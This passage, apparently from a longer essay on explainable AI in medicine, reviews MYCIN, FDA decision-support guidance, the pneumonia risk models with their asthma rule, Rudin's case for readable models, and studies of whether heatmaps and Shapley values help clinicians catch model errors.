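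MYCIN had the highest rating, but it led the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80. The ratings of the ten prescribers differed by more than chance would easily explain (*p* < 0.01), but that test includes the student's poor result and does not show that MYCIN was better than the specialists. It is fairer to conclude that MYCIN performed about as well as they did on these ten cases. The judges also disagreed. In one case, four of them rejected MYCIN's choice of penicillin because they would have added a second drug, while the other four had prescribed penicillin alone.

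The doctors who treated the patients also never missed a treatable organism, but this was partly because they prescribed more drugs and were less selective than MYCIN. They gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

Yu and colleagues showed the judges only the prescriptions. The results are therefore evidence of MYCIN's reliability, but the study did not test whether its explanations would have helped a doctor notice when it was wrong.

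In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, first published in 1981, Teach and Shortliffe asked 146 physicians to rate 15 possible demands on a computer consultant from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The physicians rated the ability to explain its decisions highest, with an average of 1.42, ahead of being portable and available at any time (1.14). They gave negative ratings to the demands that a program never make an incorrect diagnosis (−0.45) and never make an error in planning treatment (−0.25).

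These answers do not show that doctors preferred explanation to accuracy, because the questionnaire did not offer that choice. It had an item about never making a mistake, which doctors do not expect of human colleagues either, but none about being as accurate as a specialist. The sample was also favourable, since 85 of the physicians had signed up for a course on medical computing and the other 61 were the 41% who replied from a group connected with Stanford. The survey is good evidence that these doctors disliked advice without reasons, but it can't show that explanations would have led them to use a program, or to use it well.

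### Why it never entered routine use

The team had intended to test MYCIN on hospital wards but never did, and it stopped developing the program's medical knowledge in 1978. *Major Lessons from This Work* gives mostly practical reasons. MYCIN ran only on expensive research computers that hospitals did not have. Doctors usually had to type answers to 50 or 60 questions per consultation, even when another computer in the same building already held the information. They could not volunteer an important fact and had to wait for the program to ask about it. MYCIN gave advice on only a narrow range of infections, and doctors at a teaching hospital could telephone a specialist instead.

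Money was also a problem. Agencies interested in medicine wanted a finished product, and those interested in computer science would not pay for the medical side. After three years of support from the National Institutes of Health, the team could fund only the computing research.

The explanations also had weaknesses. According to the chapter, a doctor could not quickly see why MYCIN reasoned as it did. MYCIN did well in tests and could give reasons, but it never became a practical tool. Its developers later called it naive to have thought that a proven need and high performance would be enough. Because MYCIN was never used on the wards, its failure is not evidence about whether explanations make doctors trust a program. *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (1987), an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, reported that few, if any, such programs were then active as consultants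 to physicians.

### What a list of rules leaves out

The most important criticism of MYCIN's explanations came from inside the project. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls writing an essay in 1975 about why one simple rule was so hard to understand. The rule was not to give the antibiotic tetracycline to young children. If a doctor asked about it, MYCIN could display the rule and the child's age, but it could not add that tetracycline permanently stains developing teeth, because nobody had put that fact into the program. MYCIN could give the right advice without it, but a doctor needs it to judge, for example, whether to break the rule when a child is dangerously ill and no other drug will work.

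Clancey found the same gap when he built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. Contrary to the team's assumption, knowledge good enough to solve cases was not good enough to teach from. A rule such as "A suggests B" might leave out a chain of causes linking A to B. The specialist who supplied the rule knew the chain, but the student saw only A and B and had to memorise the rule as an isolated fact.

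*The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey's main paper on the problem, names three kinds of missing knowledge. *Support* knowledge is the reason a rule holds, such as the staining of teeth. *Structural* knowledge is how the subject is organised, such as the fact that viral meningitis is a kind of infection. *Strategic* knowledge is the plan for approaching a case. MYCIN's strategy was often hidden inside its rules. For example, the program was not supposed to ask about the skin lesions typical of *Pseudomonas* bacteria unless it already had some evidence for *Pseudomonas*, so the programmers made that evidence a condition of the rule. A doctor who read the rule could easily think the condition was there for a medical reason, when its purpose was to control which questions the program asked.

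MYCIN also used the same form of rule for very different kinds of claim. The claim that all *E. coli* are gram-negative rods is true by definition. The link between outbreaks of one kind of meningitis and crowded living conditions is a statistical correlation, and the claim that streptomycin can cause deafness is about cause and effect. A doctor would treat exceptions to these three claims very differently, but the form of the rules did not distinguish them.

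In *NEOMYCIN* (1981), Clancey and Letsinger responded with a new program that stored the general strategy of diagnosis separately from causal rules, rules linking findings to diseases, and plain facts. The program could then explicitly represent a step such as comparing competing diagnoses, so that a tutoring program could teach students when to consider a particular infection and what else to consider with it.

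William Swartout, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concentrated on the missing reasons. He gave his system XPLAIN, which he described in 1983, information about causes and effects in the body and general principles of treatment, rather than finished rules. From these, XPLAIN wrote a program that advised on doses of the heart drug digitalis. Because it recorded how it had derived each step, it could justify the steps as well as list them. If a doctor asked why the program needed the level of calcium in the blood, XPLAIN could answer that high calcium, like digitalis, makes dangerous heart rhythms more likely.

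Both redesigns depended on people who knew the reasons and could write them down, so neither could give a reason that medicine had not yet found.

### The same demand in US law

Doctors' wish to see the reasons for a recommendation now has legal consequences in the United States. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates devices, explains how it interprets the exemption in its nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

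Software has to meet four conditions to be exempt. It must not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart tracings. It must work with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and treatment guidelines. It must support the judgement of a health professional, so software for patients does not qualify. It must also be meant to let the professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations instead of relying primarily on them.

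To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers provide, in plain language:

- the purpose of the software, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the information it needs about a patient, and why that information is relevant
- the general method behind the recommendations, the data used to develop it and the results of clinical tests, including groups of patients for whom it is untested or less dependable
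- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected data

The FDA adds in its guidance that seeing how the logic applied to the particular patient helps a professional understand the recommendation. It also warns against overloading people with information. Software for urgent decisions fails the condition no matter how much information it displays, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review it. In these cases the FDA is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion.

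The FDA's current guidance dates from January 2026. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) recounts that critics of the 2022 version had argued it imposed conditions not in the statute. Under the revised text, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of the guidance's examples, software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, is close to MYCIN. MYCIN's own advice on meningitis might still not meet the conditions, because the disease is an emergency.

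The guidance does not exclude opaque models as such. It lists "AI/ML techniques" among the methods a developer might describe, and it does not require anyone to follow the computation step by step. But it gives an example of a trained model that fails. The software suggests follow-up after a mammogram, and its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. They do not adequately disclose which information it takes from the patient's record, and they do not show which variables most influenced a recommendation. They also give too little detail about the data for a doctor to judge whether the results apply to other patients.

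The developers could fix the first two faults with better documentation, even if the model stayed opaque. To fix the third, they would need to give some explanation of individual results. A readable model could provide this directly, while an opaque one would need an after-the-fact method such as LIME. The FDA says developers may sometimes need to test whether their software is usable enough to meet the condition, but it sets no test of whether a list of influential variables is faithful to the model.

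Software that fails any of the conditions can still be legal, but it remains a device, and the FDA can require evidence that it is safe and effective before it goes on sale. Software that analyses X-rays is always a device, because no explanation would exempt it.

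## Predicting death from pneumonia with a model doctors can read

MYCIN's rules came from specialists, who usually had a medical reason for each one even when the program could not show it. A model trained on patients' records can learn a rule that no specialist would have written. A well-known example comes from a project at the University of Pittsburgh in the 1990s, whose members included Bruce Buchanan, an editor of the book on MYCIN.

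The team wanted to help doctors decide which patients with pneumonia could safely stay at home. Home treatment costs far less than a hospital stay, and people with mild pneumonia are usually more comfortable at home. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the ideal model as one that needs only a few facts about the patient and that a doctor could work through on paper.

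In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight kinds of model using the records of 14,199 adults admitted with pneumonia to 78 American hospitals. Each record contained 46 facts, such as the patient's age, other diseases, blood tests and X-ray findings. About 11% of the patients had died. The researchers built the models from 9,847 records and tested them on the other 4,352. One model was a neural network with about 600 weights. The more readable models included a set of if-then rules and a logistic regression, which multiplies each fact by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

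Overall accuracy was a poor way to judge these models. Ambrosino and colleagues' most accurate set of rules was right about 90% of patients, but it labelled almost everyone low-risk, and about 10% of the people with that label died. The doctors on the project wanted that death rate to be about 1%. A set of rules that met their standard labelled 35% of patients low-risk and was right about only 45% of patients overall, because it withheld the low-risk label from many patients who survived.

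Cooper and colleagues therefore used each of the eight models to select the patients with the lowest predicted risk of death, and counted how many of them had died. The results hardly differed. When they selected about 30% of the patients, fewer than 1.5% of those had died, whichever model they used.

The network's lead over logistic regression was wider on other data. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, used 2,287 records, including some from patients treated at home, to predict death, severe complications or emergency admission to intensive care. They compared models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who had such an outcome than to a random patient who did not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. A neural network scored highest, at 0.863,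 and logistic regression scored 0.774. But logistic regression had scored 0.829 with half as much training data, so something probably went wrong in building the 0.774 model. A set of learned rules scored 0.851, which was not significantly worse than the network.

### The rule about asthma

On one of the project's datasets, the rule-learning program produced a rule that patients with asthma have a *lower* risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe this in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. Rich Caruana had been on the original team.

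Asthmatic patients with pneumonia did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. Without hospital treatment, though, they are at much higher risk. A program that used the rule to decide who could go home would have sent away people whose good chances of survival depended on staying in the hospital.

Cooper and colleagues' 1997 data covered only patients in hospital, so they had to assume that anyone with a very low risk of death there would also have a very low risk at home. They stated this assumption openly, but it fails for patients with asthma. A trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital would have provided the ideal data, but they considered it unethical. Testing the models on more hospital records could not have exposed the mistake, because the asthma patients in those records would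 have received the same intensive care and the asthma rule's predictions would still have been correct.

The team concluded that the neural network must have learned the same pattern. They could have confirmed this by giving the network the same patient's record with and without asthma, and they could have fixed it, for example by retraining the network without asthmatic patients. But they worried about the patterns they had not thought of. Caruana and colleagues give the example of pregnant women, who might also receive more aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. Somebody has to think of pregnancy before they can check the network for that pattern, whereas a person reading a list of rules may find a dangerous one without having suspected it.

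The team therefore rejected the network for use on patients and continued only with readable models such as logistic regression. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the team could correct it by changing one weight. *A Prediction Rule to Identify Low-Risk Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia* (Fine, Auble and colleagues, 1997) describes another readable tool, derived from 14,199 inpatients, that sorts patients into five classes of risk.

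### A sum of curves

Logistic regression is readable partly because it is rigid. Unless someone first divides age into ranges, each extra year has to add the same amount to the score, whether the patient is 30 or 80. Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 records with a more flexible kind of model, which replaces each straight line with a curve:

*g*(E[*y*]) = *β*<sub>0</sub> + Σ *f*<sub>j</sub>(*x*<sub>j</sub>) + Σ *f*<sub>ij</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>, *x*<sub>j</sub>)

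Here *y* is 1 if the patient dies and 0 if the patient survives, so its expected value, E[*y*], is the probability of death, *p*. The function *g* converts this probability into log odds, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], a scale on which separate contributions can be added. The baseline, *β*<sub>0</sub>, is about −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of about 10%. Each *x*<sub>j</sub> is one fact about the patient, and *f*<sub>j</sub> is a curve that gives the number of points to add or subtract for each value of that fact. The last sum covers pairs of facts whose effects depend on each other, such as age and cancer, and a doctor can view each pair as a coloured map.

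A training program first builds the curves from many small decision trees that each use only one fact. It then ranks all 1,035 possible pairs of facts by how much they help explain the remaining errors. The pneumonia model kept ten pairs in addition to the 46 single facts, for a total of 56 terms.

Suppose two 45-year-olds arrive with pneumonia, identical except that one has asthma. The baseline and age points below are close to those in the real model, but the other numbers are invented.

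| Term | Patient without asthma | Patient with asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| Age 45 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| All other terms except asthma | −1.85 | −1.85 |
| Asthma | 0.00 | −0.40 |
| Total score | −4.30 | −4.70 |
| Predicted risk of death | 1.3% | 0.9% |

The last row is calculated with *p* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−score</sup>). If the hospital sent home everyone with a risk below 1%, it would admit the patient without asthma and send the asthmatic home. Doctors who saw the asthma term could delete it, giving both patients a risk of 1.3%, or change it to +0.40, raising the asthmatic's risk to 2.0%. They would have to choose the new value using their own judgement, because the records cannot show what happens to asthmatics who stay at home.

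The extra flexibility did not make the model less accurate than opaque ones. Caruana and colleagues also tried the method on a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving. The table gives the AUC of each model on both problems.

| Model | Readable in form? | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
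| Sum of curves | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Sum of curves with pairs | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (trees built in sequence) | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The comparison did not include a new neural network. But Caruana and colleagues recall that the original network's AUC on the pneumonia data was about 0.02 higher than logistic regression's, which would put it at about 0.86, level with the best sum of curves.

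### What the curves revealed

The new model had also learned to predict lower risk for patients with asthma. Its curves showed the same pattern for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, and recommend removing or editing the model's terms for these conditions if further investigation confirms this.

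The curve for heart rate had an odd shape because the records contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. The database had stored both normal and missing measurements as zero, the value for 91% of patients. The curve for age was flat until about 50 and then rose, with small jumps at 67 and 86. The jump at 67 might be related to retirement and changes in health insurance. The jump at 86 might occur because doctors treat very old patients differently, or it might be an accident of the data.

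Nobody can settle such questions by looking at the curves, because the model records correlations, and some of its curves would change if the developers added or removed other variables. Readers recognised the asthma term as a mistake because they already knew that asthma is dangerous. A false pattern that seemed medically plausible would be much harder to spot.

A model's size also limits how much of it people can inspect. The model that predicts returns to hospital used 3,956 facts about each patient and had more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues accept that experts cannot examine so many carefully, so they sort the terms by how much each one contributes to a particular patient's risk. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the top of the list showed 19 hospital stays in the past year. A doctor can make sense of that prediction, but a dangerous term could go unnoticed among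 the thousands that nobody reads.

### Rudin's case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018), the computer scientist who objected to ProPublica's model of COMPAS, argues that people should stop using opaque models where readable ones would do. The core of the argument is:

1. An after-the-fact explanation of an opaque model must be unfaithful somewhere.
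2. When the data form a table whose columns mean something to people, a readable model is often about as accurate as an opaque one.
3. People making high-stakes decisions should therefore prefer readable models, which provide their own faithful explanations.

The reasoning behind the unfaithfulness claim is that if an explanation matched the opaque model in every case, people could use the explanation instead of the model. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, a doctor cannot tell whether a particular patient is in the other 10%.

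This is a strong objection to simple models meant to stand in for complicated ones. It is weaker against an explanation of a single result, which can leave things out and still be correct about what it includes. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even approximations can help doctors understand how a system behaves, justify their decisions and make more accurate ones, a claim that has to be tested in experiments.

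Rudin's evidence about accuracy comes largely from practice. On records from Broward County, Florida, three rules using only age, sex and earlier offences were about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In a 2018 competition to predict who would fail to repay a loan, the organisers asked for an opaque model with an explanation, but readable models performed just as well. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. Readable results helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm could.

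Rudin also suggests why accurate simple models might be common. A limited set of data often cannot distinguish between many different models that all predict about equally well. The larger and more varied this group is, the more likely it is to include a simple model. This is a conjecture, and it does not make the simple model easy to find. One method searches for the list of rules that minimises

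error rate + *λ* × number of rules

where *λ* is the price of an extra rule. With *λ* = 0.01, the program adds a rule only if doing so reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Without clever shortcuts, the search could take longer than anyone can wait, even for a fairly small table.

The pneumonia studies support Rudin on this point, provided the readable model is well built. The sum of curves matched or beat the opaque models that Caruana and colleagues tried, but the weak logistic regression of 2005 fell far behind the network. These results are at least a decade old, so they do not show that readable models can keep up with the best current methods for data in tables.

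The claim is much less plausible for images. The columns of a medical table have meanings, such as age or heart rate, but a single pixel means almost nothing, so a curve for each pixel would not help a doctor. Rudin acknowledges that deep neural networks have large advantages with images and proposes making the networks themselves more readable. One design identifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with stored examples, such as the head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow, and adding up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the ordinary networks its developers built it from. A user can see which parts the network matched, but not why it counts two patches as alike, because it has learned its own measure of similarity.

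Sequences pose the same problem as images. The effect of one letter in a genome depends on the letters around it, so a separate curve for each position would not help the biologist with the wheat fungus much. A readable model might still work if researchers first turned the genome into a table of meaningful facts, such as whether each gene resembles a known infection gene, but they would have to know which facts matter.

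Rudin's conclusion is persuasive where a readable model is equally accurate, and it applies to more than explanations. A judge who can read a model can see that it ignores the seriousness of the current crime and allow for that. Short models also reduce the chance of data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1% of answers, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one error. Rudin suggests a rule against using an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable one exists. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task, which would at least ensure that someone tries them.

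### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

*Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, by the philosopher Alex London (2019), bears on whether doctors should use an opaque model if it really is more accurate. London objects to holding programs to a standard of explanation that medicine itself often fails to meet. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. Medical theories about causes are often incomplete or wrong, so a treatment may be useless despite a convincing explanation, or save lives without one. London thinks it can matter more to verify that something works than to explain it.

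The comparison with aspirin is a good answer to the view that doctors should never rely on what they cannot explain, but the pneumonia models were not tested the way drugs are. A drug trial measures what happens to patients who take the drug. The pneumonia tests measured how well the models predicted deaths among patients whose treatment doctors had already chosen, not what would happen if doctors followed the models' advice. A model with the asthma rule could therefore do well on such a test and still cause deaths if doctors followed it.

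London's standard would require a trial of the decisions doctors make with a model's help. Cooper and colleagues proposed one in 1997 that would compare doctors who had this help with doctors who did not. The Pittsburgh team planned a clinical trial and rejected the network because it might endanger some participants. Reading the model was a safety check before the trial and could not replace it. Even a successful trial might conceal harm to a small group, since better average results for everyone else could mask a few deaths among asthmatics.

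*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the wider debate, finds a compelling case against opaque programs that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

### A clear model that did not help people catch mistakes

Rudin's argument assumes that people can make good use of a model they can read. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, with four experiments on 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model, a weighted sum of either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some saw the weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only the predicted price. The researchers chose the apartments so that, with one exception, all versions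 gave the same prediction, so any difference in behaviour came from how they had presented the model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve new ones. People who saw the clear model with two facts were best at guessing what it would predict (*p* < 0.001). But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the opaque model of eight facts followed theirs (*p* = 0.5). Most people would have done better to accept the model's price.

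The last two apartments tested whether people would catch the model's mistakes. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and because the model added $350,000 for each bathroom, its prediction was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected the prediction *less* than people who could not (*p* = 0.003). A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to those in the rest of the United States, gave the same result.

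The harm disappeared in the third experiment, in which 1,000 people made their own estimates before they saw the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the strange layout, so in the fourth experiment they warned half of the 800 participants that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Without the warning, people with the clear model again did worse than people with the opaque one, but with it the two groups did not differ significantly.

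The participants were members of the public pricing apartments, and doctors reading a pneumonia model might do better. Still, the experiments show that being able to predict a model's output is different from being able to catch its errors. They also offer a point in favour of readable models, because the researchers knew which apartments would fool the model from reading its weights and noticing how much it added for a bathroom. The researchers had time to study the whole model, as the Pittsburgh team did when it found the asthma rule, while the participants had to judge one apartment after another. A hospital could likewise have specialists examine and correct the curves before anyone uses the model. Doctors on the ward could then record their own judgement before seeing the prediction, and be warned when a patient is unlike most in the training data.

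## Chest X-rays: explanations added after the fact

Doctors could correct the pneumonia model because each of its curves stood for something they knew about, such as age or asthma. A network that classifies X-rays has no such curves, so developers usually add an explanation afterwards. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated such explanations. Grad-CAM, which produces heatmaps, was the most common method, appearing in 20 studies. SHAP, which uses Shapley values, was second with nine.

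### Heatmaps

A heatmap is a coloured layer over an image that marks the parts with the most influence on the model's output. Most methods for making heatmaps use gradients. The gradient for a pixel measures how much the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter, and a computer can calculate it for every pixel at once.

Gradients alone can mislead. When a network is already close to certain, a small change to an important pixel may hardly affect the output. A method called Expected Gradients therefore starts from a different reference image, changes it gradually into the image in question, and adds up each pixel's influence along the way. The score for pixel *i* is

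*φ*<sub>i</sub> = average of (*x*<sub>i</sub> − *x*′<sub>i</sub>) × ∂*f*/∂*x*<sub>i</sub>

where *x*<sub>i</sub> is the pixel's brightness in the image, *x*′<sub>i</sub> its brightness in the reference image, and ∂*f*/∂*x*<sub>i</sub> the gradient. The average covers many reference images and many points on the way from each one to the image. A pixel scores highly if it differs from the references and the model is sensitive to the difference. Grad-CAM is coarser. It applies gradients to the patterns that the network detects in its last image-processing layer, and usually produces a few smooth patches of colour.

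A heatmap shows which pixels influenced a network's output, but not what the network detected there. A bright patch over a lung could mean that the network responded to a tumour, a rib or a flaw in the image. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, quote Rudin's complaint that these maps explain nothing "except where the network is looking". Some maps don't show even that accurately. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, cite earlier research in which some kinds of heatmap barely changed when researchers replaced a network's weights with random numbers, so those heatmaps can't be showing what the network learned.

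### Shapley values

In the 1950s the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a team's earnings among its members when each member's contribution depends on who else is on the team. The same method can divide a prediction among a model's inputs.

Suppose a model predicts the probability of pneumonia from two signs, fever and low oxygen. It gives 10% for a patient with neither sign, 20% for fever alone, 30% for low oxygen alone and 60% for both. Having both signs therefore raises the prediction by 50 percentage points, and the question is how much of that increase to credit to each sign.

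Fever adds 10 points if it comes first, but 30 if it comes after low oxygen. Shapley's method adds the signs in every possible order and averages the points each one adds.

| Order | Points from fever | Points from low oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| Fever first | 20 − 10 = 10 | 60 − 20 = 40 |
| Low oxygen first | 60 − 30 = 30 | 30 − 10 = 20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 20 | 30 |

The two values add up to the 50 points. SHAP usually measures from the model's average prediction instead of a patient with no signs, and it fills in missing inputs with values from other patients. The number of combinations doubles with each input, so an exact calculation soon becomes impractical. The 46 facts in the pneumonia records would have about 70 trillion combinations, so programs normally use shortcuts or estimate the values from a sample of combinations.

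Shapley values don't show how the inputs work together. A second model could give 30% for fever alone and 40% for low oxygen alone, but still 10% for neither and 60% for both. In this model, fever adds 20 points and low oxygen adds 30, whichever is added first, so the Shapley values are the same as before. A doctor who sees only these values cannot tell which model produced them. But if the patient's oxygen returned to normal, the first model's prediction would fall to 20% and the second's only to 30%.

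### How heatmaps exposed faulty COVID-19 detectors

In 2020 several research groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays very accurately. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee investigated what such networks had learned. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the final version in 2021. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek were medical students working on doctorates in computer science, and they built and examined hundreds of models.

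In the usual training data, the 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 came from a single American hospital, and the 408 with COVID-19 came from journal articles and websites. A network could therefore get the right answers by recognising which collection an image belonged to, without learning anything about the disease.

DeGrave and Janizek trained some networks on these images and others on two collections from the Valencia region of Spain, then tested each kind of network on both sets of data. The AUC was about 0.99 on new images from the collections used in training, but only 0.70 to 0.76 on images from the other set. The researchers say the first kind of network lost half its predictive performance, presumably measuring from 0.5, the score for guessing. Simpler networks did no better.

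Heatmaps suggested why. Some highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted the letters marking the patient's left or right side, arrows added to the image, or the image's edges. Others highlighted the diaphragm or the outline of the heart, which radiologists do not routinely use to look for COVID-19.

The researchers then tested these suspicions by editing images. In one experiment, they swapped the side markers between X-rays of a patient with COVID-19 and a patient without it. For the patient without the disease, the model's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to roughly even. When the researchers moved random patches of the same size, only about four in 1,000 raised the odds more. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image also increased the predicted risk, because people with COVID-19 tended to be in that position in the training images.

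Tests at a new hospital can miss this kind of fault. The difference in positioning was present in both datasets, so a network could use it and still score well on images from elsewhere. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. These detectors probably did little harm, since DeGrave told Healthcare in Europe that their clinical use was "rare or nonexistent".

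Better data can remove some of these shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, a widely available set of COVID-19 X-rays, but not in three sets curated by medical professionals. One of the three was a Spanish collection that DeGrave and Janizek had used. The two results are compatible because a collection can lack one shortcut but contain another, or can gain one when it is combined with other images.

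DeGrave and Janizek, who were looking for faults, could use the heatmaps as explanations. They could compare many images, knew where the images had come from, and could check each suspicion with an experiment. They argue that networks should pass this kind of examination before doctors use them. Their work is a good reason to give heatmaps to developers and auditors, but it doesn't show that a heatmap would help a doctor with a single patient.

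### Clinicians who followed a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023, which the university describes in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

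Each participant first assessed two patients unaided, then six with the help of a model's predictions. Three of the predictions came from a model trained to be reasonably accurate and three from a deliberately biased one. One biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. About half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps. The biased models' heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as bones whose low density is a sign of age.

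Unaided, the participants were right 73% of the time. The table shows how the models changed this.

| Help from the model | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Sound model, prediction only | +2.9 |
| Sound model, prediction and heatmap | +4.4 |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 |
| Biased model, prediction and heatmap | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the heatmaps recovered only about two of the eleven points lost, and this difference could easily have arisen by chance. The real benefit could still be several points, but the study shows that the heatmaps did not come close to making up the loss.

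Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice the problem, because the heatmaps highlighted only areas unrelated to the patient's condition. Most of the lost accuracy came from diagnosing diseases that patients did not have. The participants took an online survey, were younger than average for their professions, and were not radiologists, who might have understood the heatmaps better.

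It is unclear why the heatmaps failed. To benefit from one, a clinician has to know what the colours mean, notice that they are in the wrong place and decide to ignore the prediction. An explanation may also draw attention to the model's answer. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* suggests that explanations can anchor people to the model's interpretation of a problem, especially under time pressure. It also suggests that making a judgement before seeing the model's advice can reduce this anchoring, as did the experiments on apartment prices.

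### Newer trials

The best evidence for heatmaps comes from Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*. They asked radiologists to look for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which contained at least one. All the radiologists saw a score from a model, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap. The heatmap raised balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on X-rays with and without lesions, by 4.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). Factory workers checking circuit boards for defects gained 7.7 points from heatmaps in a similar experiment.

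These results are compatible with Jabbour's. Lung lesions are often small and easy to overlook, so a heatmap from a reasonably good model can help by showing a radiologist where to look. The radiologist can then judge the spot directly, much as the astronomers checked possible asteroid trails. In the Michigan study, the clinicians instead had to infer from a heatmap that the model was unsound. Senoner's model also made mistakes, but unlike the Michigan model, it was not designed to make the same mistake repeatedly.

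In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) tested a different kind of explanation with ten clinicians, who estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days unaided, 15.7 days with a model's predictions, and 14.3 days when they also saw which parts of earlier images the model had matched to the new one. The last improvement was not statistically significant. Some clinicians did worse with the explanations, and nothing the researchers knew about the clinicians beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit. The clinicians' confidence in their estimates nevertheless rose slightly.

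There is less evidence of this kind for Shapley values. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, 20 physicians predicted how patients with lung cancer would respond to treatment, first alone and then with a model and explanations based on Shapley values. With that help, they correctly identified 87% of the patients whose disease would come under control, up from 72%, and their overall accuracy rose from 57% to 65%. But everyone who saw the model's predictions seems to have seen the explanations too, so the predictions alone might account for the whole gain.

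In the review by Ud Din and colleagues, whether explanations seemed to help depended on what researchers measured. Of 33 studies that measured clinicians' trust or confidence, 24 found that explanations increased it. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations stopped clinicians from accepting a model's mistakes. Two found that explanations helped, and both used designs made for that purpose, such as showing arguments for opposing diagnoses. Two found that explanations made clinicians more likely to accept mistakes, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies with a negative result, clinicians followed 86% of the predictions that the researchers knew to be wrong.

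Most of the 51 studies were small, and the reviewers rated only eight as having a low risk of bias. In one of these eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% with heatmaps as well, but the gain from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant. In another, 45 physicians in a working emergency department were given a model with heatmaps and did not change their diagnoses in response to it.

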